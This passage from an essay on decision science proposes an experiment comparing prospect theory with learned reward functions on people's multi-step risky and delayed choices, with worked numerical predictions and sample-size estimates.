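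However, a new story does not change the odds or the number of stages, so this is a milder test than predicting behaviour in a changed problem. Centaur's input also includes the participant's earlier choices, so it can pick up habits without representing what the person wants. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that good predictions do not make it a theory of the mind, and point out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any person. Centaur is mainly useful here as a benchmark for comparing model families. If it predicts a set of multi-step choices much better than prospect theory or a learned reward does, those models are missing a systematic pattern in the choices, but the comparison doesn't show what that pattern is.

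### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have fitted both prospect theory and a learned reward function to the same people's multi-step choices. Such a study is feasible with existing methods and would need two sessions per participant.

In the first session, people would compare risky plans before any uncertainty resolves. For example, they might choose between "if you survive the first stage, take the 3,000" and "if you survive the first stage, take the lottery", with all odds and dates stated. Researchers would fit every model to some of these answers, score it on the rest, and then fix its parameters.

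In the second session, the same people would make real choices as they went along. Some problems would be the same as before, since people may choose differently when acting than when judging. In others, the researchers would change one thing at a time: the chance of surviving the first stage, the odds of the lottery or a payment date.

These changes lead to different predictions when, for example, people have to commit in advance and the chance of surviving the first stage rises from 0.25 to 0.9. With the 1992 medians, someone who weights the final outcomes once prefers the risky plan at 0.25 but narrowly prefers the safe one at 0.9. Someone who applies the weights at every stage prefers the safe plan both times. A reward function defined on the final amounts also implies the same choice both times, but which plan depends on the function.

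The last two models predict different values when the lottery's odds change. Under prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters, an 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth a sure 2,270. A learned power utility without probability weights needs an exponent of about 0.39 to give the same value. If the chance then falls to 5 percent, the lottery is worth about 2 under the learned utility and about 400 under prospect theory. Few experiments on people include such a large difference between the predictions of two models that fit the first answer equally well.

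For the choices between dates, researchers could use unpleasant work, which brings out more present bias than money does. A participant might plan to do 10 tasks on Monday instead of 11 a week later. With a present bias of 0.83, the 11 later tasks feel like 9.1 when Monday comes, so she postpones. A learned reward that counts time from the first session predicts that she keeps her plan. To guard against the possibility that she postponed because of new information, researchers could also offer wages paid much later, as Augenblick and Rabin did.

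The comparison would be fair only if the learned reward could depend on the running total and the date, and prospect theory had rules, fixed in advance, for its reference point and for whether people are naive, sophisticated or resolute. The researchers should also include a learned reward with decision weights, like the one Tung and colleagues tested on simulated judges, and ordinary expected utility with a curved utility function, which Kwon and colleagues left out. Enough people would have to face each problem for a table of average choices to show how well any model could predict them.

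A hundred people making 40 choices each would be ample for comparing models across the group, but not for deciding which model describes a particular person. Suppose people take an option 70 percent of the time, and one model predicts 70 percent while another predicts 60. The better model's cross-entropy loss is lower by an average of only 0.022 per choice, and it takes about 350 independent choices for this difference to reach two standard errors. A separate group should make a single paid choice each, to check the effects of random payment.

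The most informative result would be a learned reward that predicts new answers in the first session as well as prospect theory does, but predicts worse than prospect theory when the odds change. That would mean the learned reward had included the effect of people's decision weights. If it did just as badly relative to prospect theory on the unchanged problems, the cause would more likely be the switch from comparing plans to acting on them.
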